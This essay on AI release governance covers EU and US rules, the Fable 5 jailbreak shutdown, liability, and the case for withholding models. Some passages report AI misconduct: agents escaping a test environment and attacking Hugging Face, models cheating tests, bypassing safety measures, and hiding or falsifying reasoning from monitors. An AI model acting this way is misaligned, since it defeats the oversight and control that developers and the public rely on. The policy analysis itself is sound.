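The European Union comes closest to making developers prove safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Under the code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The company must set its criteria for that judgment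 in advance and include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

The Monday company would probably have to strengthen its safeguards or find better evidence before it released the model in Europe, because it can't treat an inconclusive test as a pass. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it decides to tolerate a 5 percent chance that the model can break into well-defended networks, the code doesn't set a lower figure. The EU's AI Office can challenge the criteria, and the Commission, whose enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. The code's strictness depends largely on how willing they are to use these powers. Companies also don't have to sign the code. Meta refused, so it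 must show another way that it complies with the Act.

| Text | Default | Who must prove | Standard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version | Extra safeguards | The developer | Hazardous capability reasonably excluded | The developer, certifying to a state agency |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Release | The state | Lack of reasonable care, or an unreasonable risk | A court |
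| RAISE Act, as first passed | Release | The state | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Release | The state | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework | A court |
| EU code of practice | Hold | The developer | Systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer, then the AI Office |

### The order of June 2: a review without a veto

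The United States has no federal law of this kind. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the order was much narrower than a draft he had rejected on May 21. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American success to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

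*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains how the review is supposed to work. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A covered model's developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order envisages that the model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, before the general public.

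The order gives officials no power to stop a release, and states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even the American drug law of 1938 let officials reject a product before the review deadline. Under the June order, a developer can decline the review, or take part and release the model whatever the officials conclude. Levi and colleagues note that a company that declines might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, so developers may feel some pressure to take part.

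### The Fable 5 shutdown

A week after Trump signed the order, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. The testing framework that the order called for did not exist yet. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had nevertheless told Anthropic they would treat the release as the order's first test case.

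On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next day, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a government official phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. An Anthropic source said the caller gave no details.

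The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Fable was shut down worldwide by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected that somebody eventually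 would.

Anthropic gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

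If this is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with Haiku, so the jailbreak added almost no marginal risk (risk beyond what would exist without the release). Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

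The comparison with weaker models applies only to Amazon's examples. With more work, a jailbreak that unlocks something harmless might unlock something worse, and on June 12 officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to check. Suppose leaving a serious jailbreak open for three days would be 200 times as bad as needlessly losing the model for three days. By the threshold formula, a pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything.

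However, a low threshold for a short pause doesn't justify a long pause. The controls stayed in place for 18 days, although after a few days of checking, the officials should have been able to show either that the jailbreak was dangerous or that the doubt had shrunk.

### What Anthropic had to prove

The order relied on a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require an export license when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of use by military intelligence agencies in countries of concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared such agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible, or why a rule about particular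 countries should cover foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The Commerce Department had often sent such private letters to companies that sell chips to China, but it had not used one to cut off every foreigner's access to an AI model.

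Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and who could restore access. A developer would need these answers to know what it had to prove.

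The burden therefore shifted entirely to Anthropic on June 12. The company had been free to release the model without anyone's permission, but now it had to satisfy the Commerce Department, which had neither published its evidence nor said what would be enough. A company in that position can only keep offering changes until officials are satisfied.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again, saying "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. The Miami Herald reports that the department's testing center,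 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for official tests. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific commitments behind the settlement remain undisclosed. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

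These terms required Anthropic to fix the reported problem and cooperate in future, but set no maximum level of risk for Fable. Lutnick said in September that the administration now trusted the company because "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

One official did describe something like a general rule to Axios, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration to make sure that the government's own security systems were ready for it. That sounds like a licensing requirement, which the June order had said it did not authorize. A developer also cannot meet this burden by itself, because even excellent evidence about a model will not make the government's systems ready.

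Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. This old objection to demanding certainty is a good one, since no company knows how to make a model that nobody can trick. A workable law would have to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify blocking or recalling a model. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it.

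ARI's blueprint suggests that in an emergency a senior official could halt a release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To get the extension, the government would need "substantial evidence" of severe harm that was present or imminent. When American courts review agencies' decisions, they usually take this phrase to mean evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, which is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. Under such a law, the order against Fable would have expired on the Monday evening unless the Commerce Department had taken its evidence to a judge.

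Elsewhere the blueprint is much stricter. When people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants the developer to stop further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. Without a rule about whose objections count, this requirement has the same weakness as strict tutiorism, because one determined critic could halt a model indefinitely.

### Were officials blocking other releases?

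In its August 2026 blueprint, ARI also claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The summary where the claim appears gives no examples.

The US government removed Fable 5 after its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the limited rollout. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes the government's approach as an "ad hoc regulatory regime" and reports that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. These cases confirm that officials were influencing releases, but two cases in one month are weak evidence that they did so regularly. There may be more cases, because a company that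 quietly delays a model to avoid trouble would leave little public trace.

The evidence for "unspecified criteria" is stronger. The administration finished its voluntary framework by August 1 but showed it only to selected companies. On September 9, more than 25 groups from the left and the right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the president asking for the framework to be published and arguing that the government should develop it openly. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the previews had generally left out smaller companies and open-source developers. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

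It is reasonable to keep some of the tests secret, because developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But the government could publish what happens after a bad result, who decides, and how a company can appeal without revealing the questions. If only large developers can read these rules, they can plan their releases, but a small developer may withhold a harmless model because it doesn't know the rules.

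On December 3, officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. The auditors may catch a company that ignores its own controls, but the announced milestones, like the earlier steps, do not specify how safe a model must be before its release.

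### Paying for harm afterwards

A government can also leave the release decision to the developer and make the developer pay for any harm the model causes. No one has to prove anything before release, and a developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. The argument is then about what a victim must prove.

Under the law of negligence, the victim must usually show, on the balance of probabilities, that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. The legal scholars Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have both proposed strict liability for some harms from advanced AI. Henson compares AI to activities that American courts class as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives.

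In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence. His main reason is that much of the benefit of a general-purpose model goes to people other than its developer. Suppose a carefully tested model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in harm, but the developer would collect only $2 billion of the benefits. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would withhold the model and society would lose a net benefit of $7 billion. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for the harm, so it could release the model.

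A negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake. If the benefits were only $2.5 billion, with the same harm and the same $2 billion for the developer, the release would make society worse off. A careful developer might still profit from it, because courts in negligence cases look mostly at precautions and seldom ask whether someone should have engaged in the activity at all. Strict liability would prevent this release. The better rule depends partly on how much of a model's value its developer can collect, and nobody has measured this well.

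Ramakrishnan wants courts to make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a company uses an AI agent to run its payroll and the agent sends the wages to a stranger, the employees would struggle to find the flaw in the developer's training or testing, because the developer has the records. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could expect, the victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would shift part of the burden to the developer, who knows most about the model.

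Neither rule works well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a release causes $1 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $100 billion, nine-tenths of the damage will go unpaid, and the developer has less reason to prevent it. Weil proposes charging for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. If a model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If it also carried a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident of this kind, punitive damages of $10 billion after that accident would make the developer expect to pay the full $1 billion. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the method works only if a smaller accident comes first.

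Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, because a test that finds one creates a document that a victim's lawyer can use. The law of 1976 gave American chemical companies a similar reason to stay ignorant. Because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He concludes that the government or neutral experts must also have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs.

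### How much evidence before a law?

Legislators who wait for proof that advanced AI causes catastrophes may get it only when one happens, but those who act early may forbid useful things for no reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But capabilities can improve suddenly, so waiting may leave society unprepared, or even make some risks impossible to reduce.

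In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should be based on evidence and should help produce more of it. They favor incentives to test models before release, more disclosure by developers, systems for tracking harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. A government could adopt all of these measures without first deciding how dangerous the models are.

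In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research while they fought regulation. Evidence about AI is also uneven. Developers choose what to disclose, harms that are easy to measure get more attention than diffuse ones, and there are no records of events that have never happened. A high standard of proof would therefore lead even careful legislators to neglect certain risks systematically.

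In practice, the two papers recommend similar things. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell list 15 regulatory objectives, such as registering models and documenting risks, that would mainly produce information. They distinguish laws that restrict what developers may do from laws that require developers to investigate and report. It makes little sense to demand proof of danger before passing the second kind of law, because its purpose is to find out whether there is a danger.

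Weighing the consequences of error supports this distinction. Suppose a reporting law would do 1 unit of harm whether or not the danger is real, and prevent 50 units if it is. The law is worth passing if the chance of danger is above 2 percent. A ban that would do 40 units of harm and prevent 100 needs a chance above 40 percent. Legislators who think the chance is about 10 percent should pass the reporting law and reject the ban, then reconsider when the reports come in. A law can also expire after a set period, nine years in ARI's blueprint, so that legislators have to decide whether the evidence still justifies it.

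This plan works only if someone reads the reports and publishes the findings. The Commerce Department's testing center, since renamed, would be a natural choice. But *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

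## Whether withholding an AI model is the safer course

The safer-way rule forbids a doubtful act only when the person can abstain without doing grave wrong. The hunter can lower his gun, and at worst he goes home without a deer. A developer deciding whether to withhold a doubtful AI model is in a different position, though people who want it withheld often assume otherwise. The company can go on using the model itself, defenders of computer systems have to do without it, rivals may release one just like it, and patients may wait longer for a cure. Each of these can make withholding harmful, though that alone doesn't show that the developer should release the model to everyone.

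### Keeping the model in-house

In November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, not just keep them for internal use. Because the sources are unnamed, outsiders can't tell how common these views are. But Anthropic agreed that internal use isn't automatically safe, and said that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves".

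Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and thieves could still steal its weights. The company may also use the model to help build its successor, so a fault that the staff miss could affect the next model.

Mills's sources gave two reasons the newest models are hard to control. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Second, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden the written reasoning that monitors read, or replaced it with a misleading version. If this is right, the evidence that internal use is safe is weakest for the models a company has most reason to withhold.

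Suppose a model would bring a 1 percent chance of disaster in its first year on sale, 0.7 points from misuse by customers and 0.3 from accidents inside the company. Withholding it lowers the total to 0.3 percent but frees the computers that would have served customers. If the staff use them to run three times as many copies of the model on their own research, and the risk of an accident rises in proportion, the total becomes 0.9 percent.

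A developer can reply that it can watch its own staff much more closely than millions of customers and can also restrict internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws to restrict such use on November 30. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and officials to be able to block either step. He would also make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

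Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait, during which a new model that advances the frontier may be used for security and safety work but not to make its successors more capable. Two weeks is a short time to find a well-hidden fault, but it gives people a chance to study a model before it influences the next one.

If it is doubtful whether a company can control its model, the safer course is to stop running it, except in the isolated tests needed to settle the doubt. Withholding the model from customers while letting staff use it freely is safer for the company's reputation, because the company can't be blamed for what customers do, but it may do little to protect the public.

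### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end. General release would have made this ability available to criminals, but withholding the model from everyone would have left the flaws in the world's software for somebody else to find.

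Anthropic instead gave the model to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public could use the model. That was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Criminals might never have found or used most of the 271 flaws, so the count doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. But an attacker with a similar model could have found the same flaws later, and Mozilla fixed them first. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, Firefox users would have been less safe. Mozilla is an unusually capable defender, however. A hospital with old, custom-built software may have nobody to run such a model or repair the flaws it finds, so the benefits of early access depend greatly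 on who receives it.

### A race between the patch and the attack

Landolt and colleagues analyze this kind of decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender who stands for everyone protecting software, and an adversary. The laboratory moves first. It can release its new model to the other two at the same time, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender and the adversary then race over the same software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

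The adversary has to find a flaw and write working attack code. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary can also study a shipped patch to learn what it fixes. Each week, a side completes its current step with probability *k*, which depends on the AI model that side uses, so the step takes 1/*k* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the adversary's two steps have estimated weekly probabilities of 0.31 and 0.26, so an attack takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks.

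The same calculation gives the average times below for a single flaw. It leaves out attacks based on a shipped patch and assumes that early access lasts long enough to cover the race.

| Laboratory's choice | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Release Mythos Preview to both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Give it to the defender first | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Withhold it, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

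Public release speeds up both the adversary and the defender, but the adversary has fewer steps to complete and finishes about three weeks earlier. If the model is withheld from both, the adversary still finishes a week and a half earlier. The defender finishes first only if it gets early access to the model.

The full game supports the same conclusion. With two flaws, the laboratory does best by giving the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and spares the defender losses equal to about three and a half weeks of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

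Landolt and colleagues obtained the weekly probabilities, which nobody has measured, by asking a language model, GPT-5.1, to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the results of published tests and estimated how often each step would succeed. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates to reflect the disagreement among the five, early access was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the trials for each new generation of models.

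This is less reassuring than it sounds, because five roles played by the same language model probably share many of its mistakes. Their disagreement shows how much the answers vary with the role, but the truth could lie well outside that range. Landolt and colleagues also had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory. They chose a value for which the choice of a head start isn't trivial, and they warn that the game doesn't give a precise duration.

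The basic argument requires a much weaker assumption than these estimates. Equal access favors the attacker as long as fixing a flaw everywhere takes longer than exploiting it once, which is very plausible for software. The argument is less helpful for biology, where a dangerous recipe cannot be patched and a vaccine may take far longer to reach people than a browser update.

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after Project Glasswing began. That is much shorter than 24 weeks, but the adversary in the game gets the full model as soon as the head start ends, whereas Fable's safeguards were meant to keep its most dangerous cyber abilities from the public. The game also assumes that the defender never leaks or misuses the model, which becomes harder to guarantee with each new partner. For a model like Mythos Preview, the safer course is to give carefully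 chosen defenders early access, keep the model from the general public, and set a date for reviewing the decision.

### When a rival will release anyway

A developer may argue that withholding a model is pointless because a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one. The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds. If criminals will be able to do the same damage with a rival's model three months from now, releasing now gives them only three extra months to do it.

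Measuring how much risk a model adds to the current level is the right way to judge a single release when nothing else depends on it. It can go badly wrong over a series of releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 0.1 percent a year, and every new model raises the current figure by a tenth. No developer thinks its model adds much risk, and every release passes the same test. After 24 releases, though, the chance is almost 1 percent a year, nearly ten times what it was.

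The post *Staged release* argues that when a new model is only slightly better than the last, there is little need to release it gradually, unless models are already near the point where a small advance could enable a catastrophe. That is sensible advice for one small step, but a developer may not know how near that point is. A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring every model against the same fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, and limiting the total increase.

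When developers judge a release by its marginal risk, two of them can also each use the other's expected release to justify their own. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week and each expects the other to release, each can conclude that its own release adds no risk, though together they cause all of the harm. The same problem arises when a company's promise to pause depends on its lead over its rivals.

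The argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway is most convincing when that release is certain and near. Even then, the time before it can be useful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile post on a partisan site, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A few months may be shorter than the 24-week head start in the game, but it would be enough to fix many of the flaws in a browser. So a developer that expects to lose its lead in three months has a reason to get its model to defenders quickly, but not much reason to give it to attackers three months early.

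### The most optimistic developer decides

Even when developers aren't racing each other, a dangerous technology is more likely to be released if several of them could release it and each acts on its own judgment, because only one has to make a mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a model's release would do more harm than good, and each developer with such a model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance of a wrongful release is 10 percent with one developer, 41 percent with five judging independently, and 88 percent with 20. The risk rises even though each developer is equally careful, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. A penitent who wanted permission for a doubtful act could likewise improve his chances by consulting a hundred theologians.

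Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can decide a model's weights are too dangerous to publish, while another publishes the weights of a similar model after hardly any testing. They found no common standard for deciding when a developer should publish, and no way for outsiders to verify that companies follow their own safety frameworks.

A developer can partly correct for the curse by treating other people's caution as evidence. Suppose a developer's review clears 80 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones, and the developer initially considers a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If its review clears the model, the chance of danger falls to about 11 percent. If it then learns that two equally accurate, independent reviews did not clear the model, the chance rises to about 72 percent. The developer should then withhold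 the model, even though its own review cleared it.

Other developers' decisions to withhold a model are evidence of danger only if danger was the reason. They may instead have lacked money or customers, so developers need to share their reasons as well as their decisions. Giving every developer a veto would also be a mistake, since the most pessimistic one would then decide for everyone. Under the safer-way rule, a developer in this position should withhold the model and compare evidence with other developers before anyone releases it.

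### Common limits

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed an agreement on shared limits that would require developers to meet a specific safety goal before passing each limit. One such goal might be to replace the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In effect, every company that signed would hold back by default, so a cautious developer would no longer have to fall behind the others.

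Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 40 percent. Important abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects more such surprises at around 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability reaches about 50 percent.

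This measure is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. But the score is averaged per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. A company that splits the passage into 12 tokens gets a score of 1.0, while one that splits it into 16 gets 0.75 and seems much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim thinks a simple comparison would be unfair to Anthropic for this reason. The companies could fix this fairly easily by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead. They would also have to use the same text, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

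A harder problem is that a model can become much more capable without improving its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list of weaknesses quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering the score. Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman says a company could probably worsen its score on purpose while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. He also says researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so a company that later crossed it, or a thief who stole its methods, could advance very suddenly. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use.

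Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that continuing past a limit is safe. If he is right, the agreement would amount to an indefinite ban on more capable models. Some supporters would accept that. Davidmanheim himself thinks the right starting point is to stop all training until there are agreed rules.

Pachocki's proposal for industry limits named neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no public response from other laboratories the day after he published it. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that the test for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models. It also said that the company's pause in September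 had come at a "real competitive cost".

The law may not allow competitors to agree to a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei wants the limits set in law, which would avoid this problem and also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement. Until such a law exists, a developer that follows the safer-way rule can offer to stop at a limit if the others do, and still withhold a model it has its own reasons to think dangerous.

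### What a delay costs

Withholding a useful model can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his own family, and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up this work. If he is right about the benefits, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

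Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month, and a company delays it by six weeks. About 1,500 people die whom the model would have saved. If the disaster the company fears would kill a million people, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.15 percentage points. In general, a delay of *t* months to a model that would save *L* lives a month has to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill *D* people by more than *tL*/*D*.

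The most optimistic assumption about the benefits is that a very advanced system would end nearly all deaths as soon as it was released. About 60 million people die each year, so on this assumption a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today. Waiting would still be the better choice if a year of safety work reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, as does the fact that any cure found using the system would have to go through trials before it saved anyone.

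Whether withholding a model is safer depends on how the developer uses the extra time. Amodei similarly rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster because, he says, developers can change the odds. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

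Anthropic's delay gives some evidence of what a company can do with the time. It postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News, the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. These are signs of real effort, but they don't show how much the risk fell.

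A company can often avoid much of the loss from withholding a model without releasing it to everyone. According to Mills, some people in the industry favor keeping the most capable models within the companies and offering access through products for science, mathematics and business. A cancer laboratory could then use a model that the general public can't. This seems safer when the benefits are urgent and the company can identify the people who would produce them. It works less well for unexpected discoveries, since the person who would have made one may not have access. Limited access also doesn't help if the company can't control the model.

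### Restricted access or open weights

The case for withholding a model is strongest when the alternative is to publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, often cheaply, to remove its safeguards, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. A license may forbid certain uses, but developers often can't enforce it. Meta's license prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

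In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. He accepts that developers may be unable to withdraw a published model, but argues that safeguards in the model are only one form of protection. Banks can also block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

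He also worries that if the best models are always closed, everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology they can't inspect or adapt. When the weights are public, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer, and outside experts can look for hidden faults. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Restricted access through a company's servers provides few of these benefits.

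Brooks's 2025 claim that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages is harder to accept now. A year later, Astra was finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and escaping its protected area. His general rule might still hold, since he would allow restrictions on an unacceptable risk, but he can no longer assume the marginal risk is tiny for every frontier model. The other protections he cites also need time to work. Software companies can fix flaws only after somebody finds them, and published weights give defenders no head start.

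Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in tiers as the evidence of its safety improves. Brooks would presume openness and require strong evidence for a restriction. The two positions overlap, because Brooks would accept a duty to have outsiders test a model before release and to document the decision. But if the tests are inconclusive, the developer may publish under Brooks's rule and has to wait under the tiered rule.

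Under the threshold formula, the same doubt can justify one kind of release and rule out another. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the company offers the model through its own servers, it would notice any danger and withdraw the model after a month. The harm would then be ten times the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, which puts the threshold at 9.1 percent, so the company may go ahead. If the company publishes the weights, the harm would continue for two years, until defenders catch up. Even if open weights double the benefits, the ratio of harm to benefit rises from 10 to 120 and the threshold falls to about 0.8 percent, so the company should keep the weights private.

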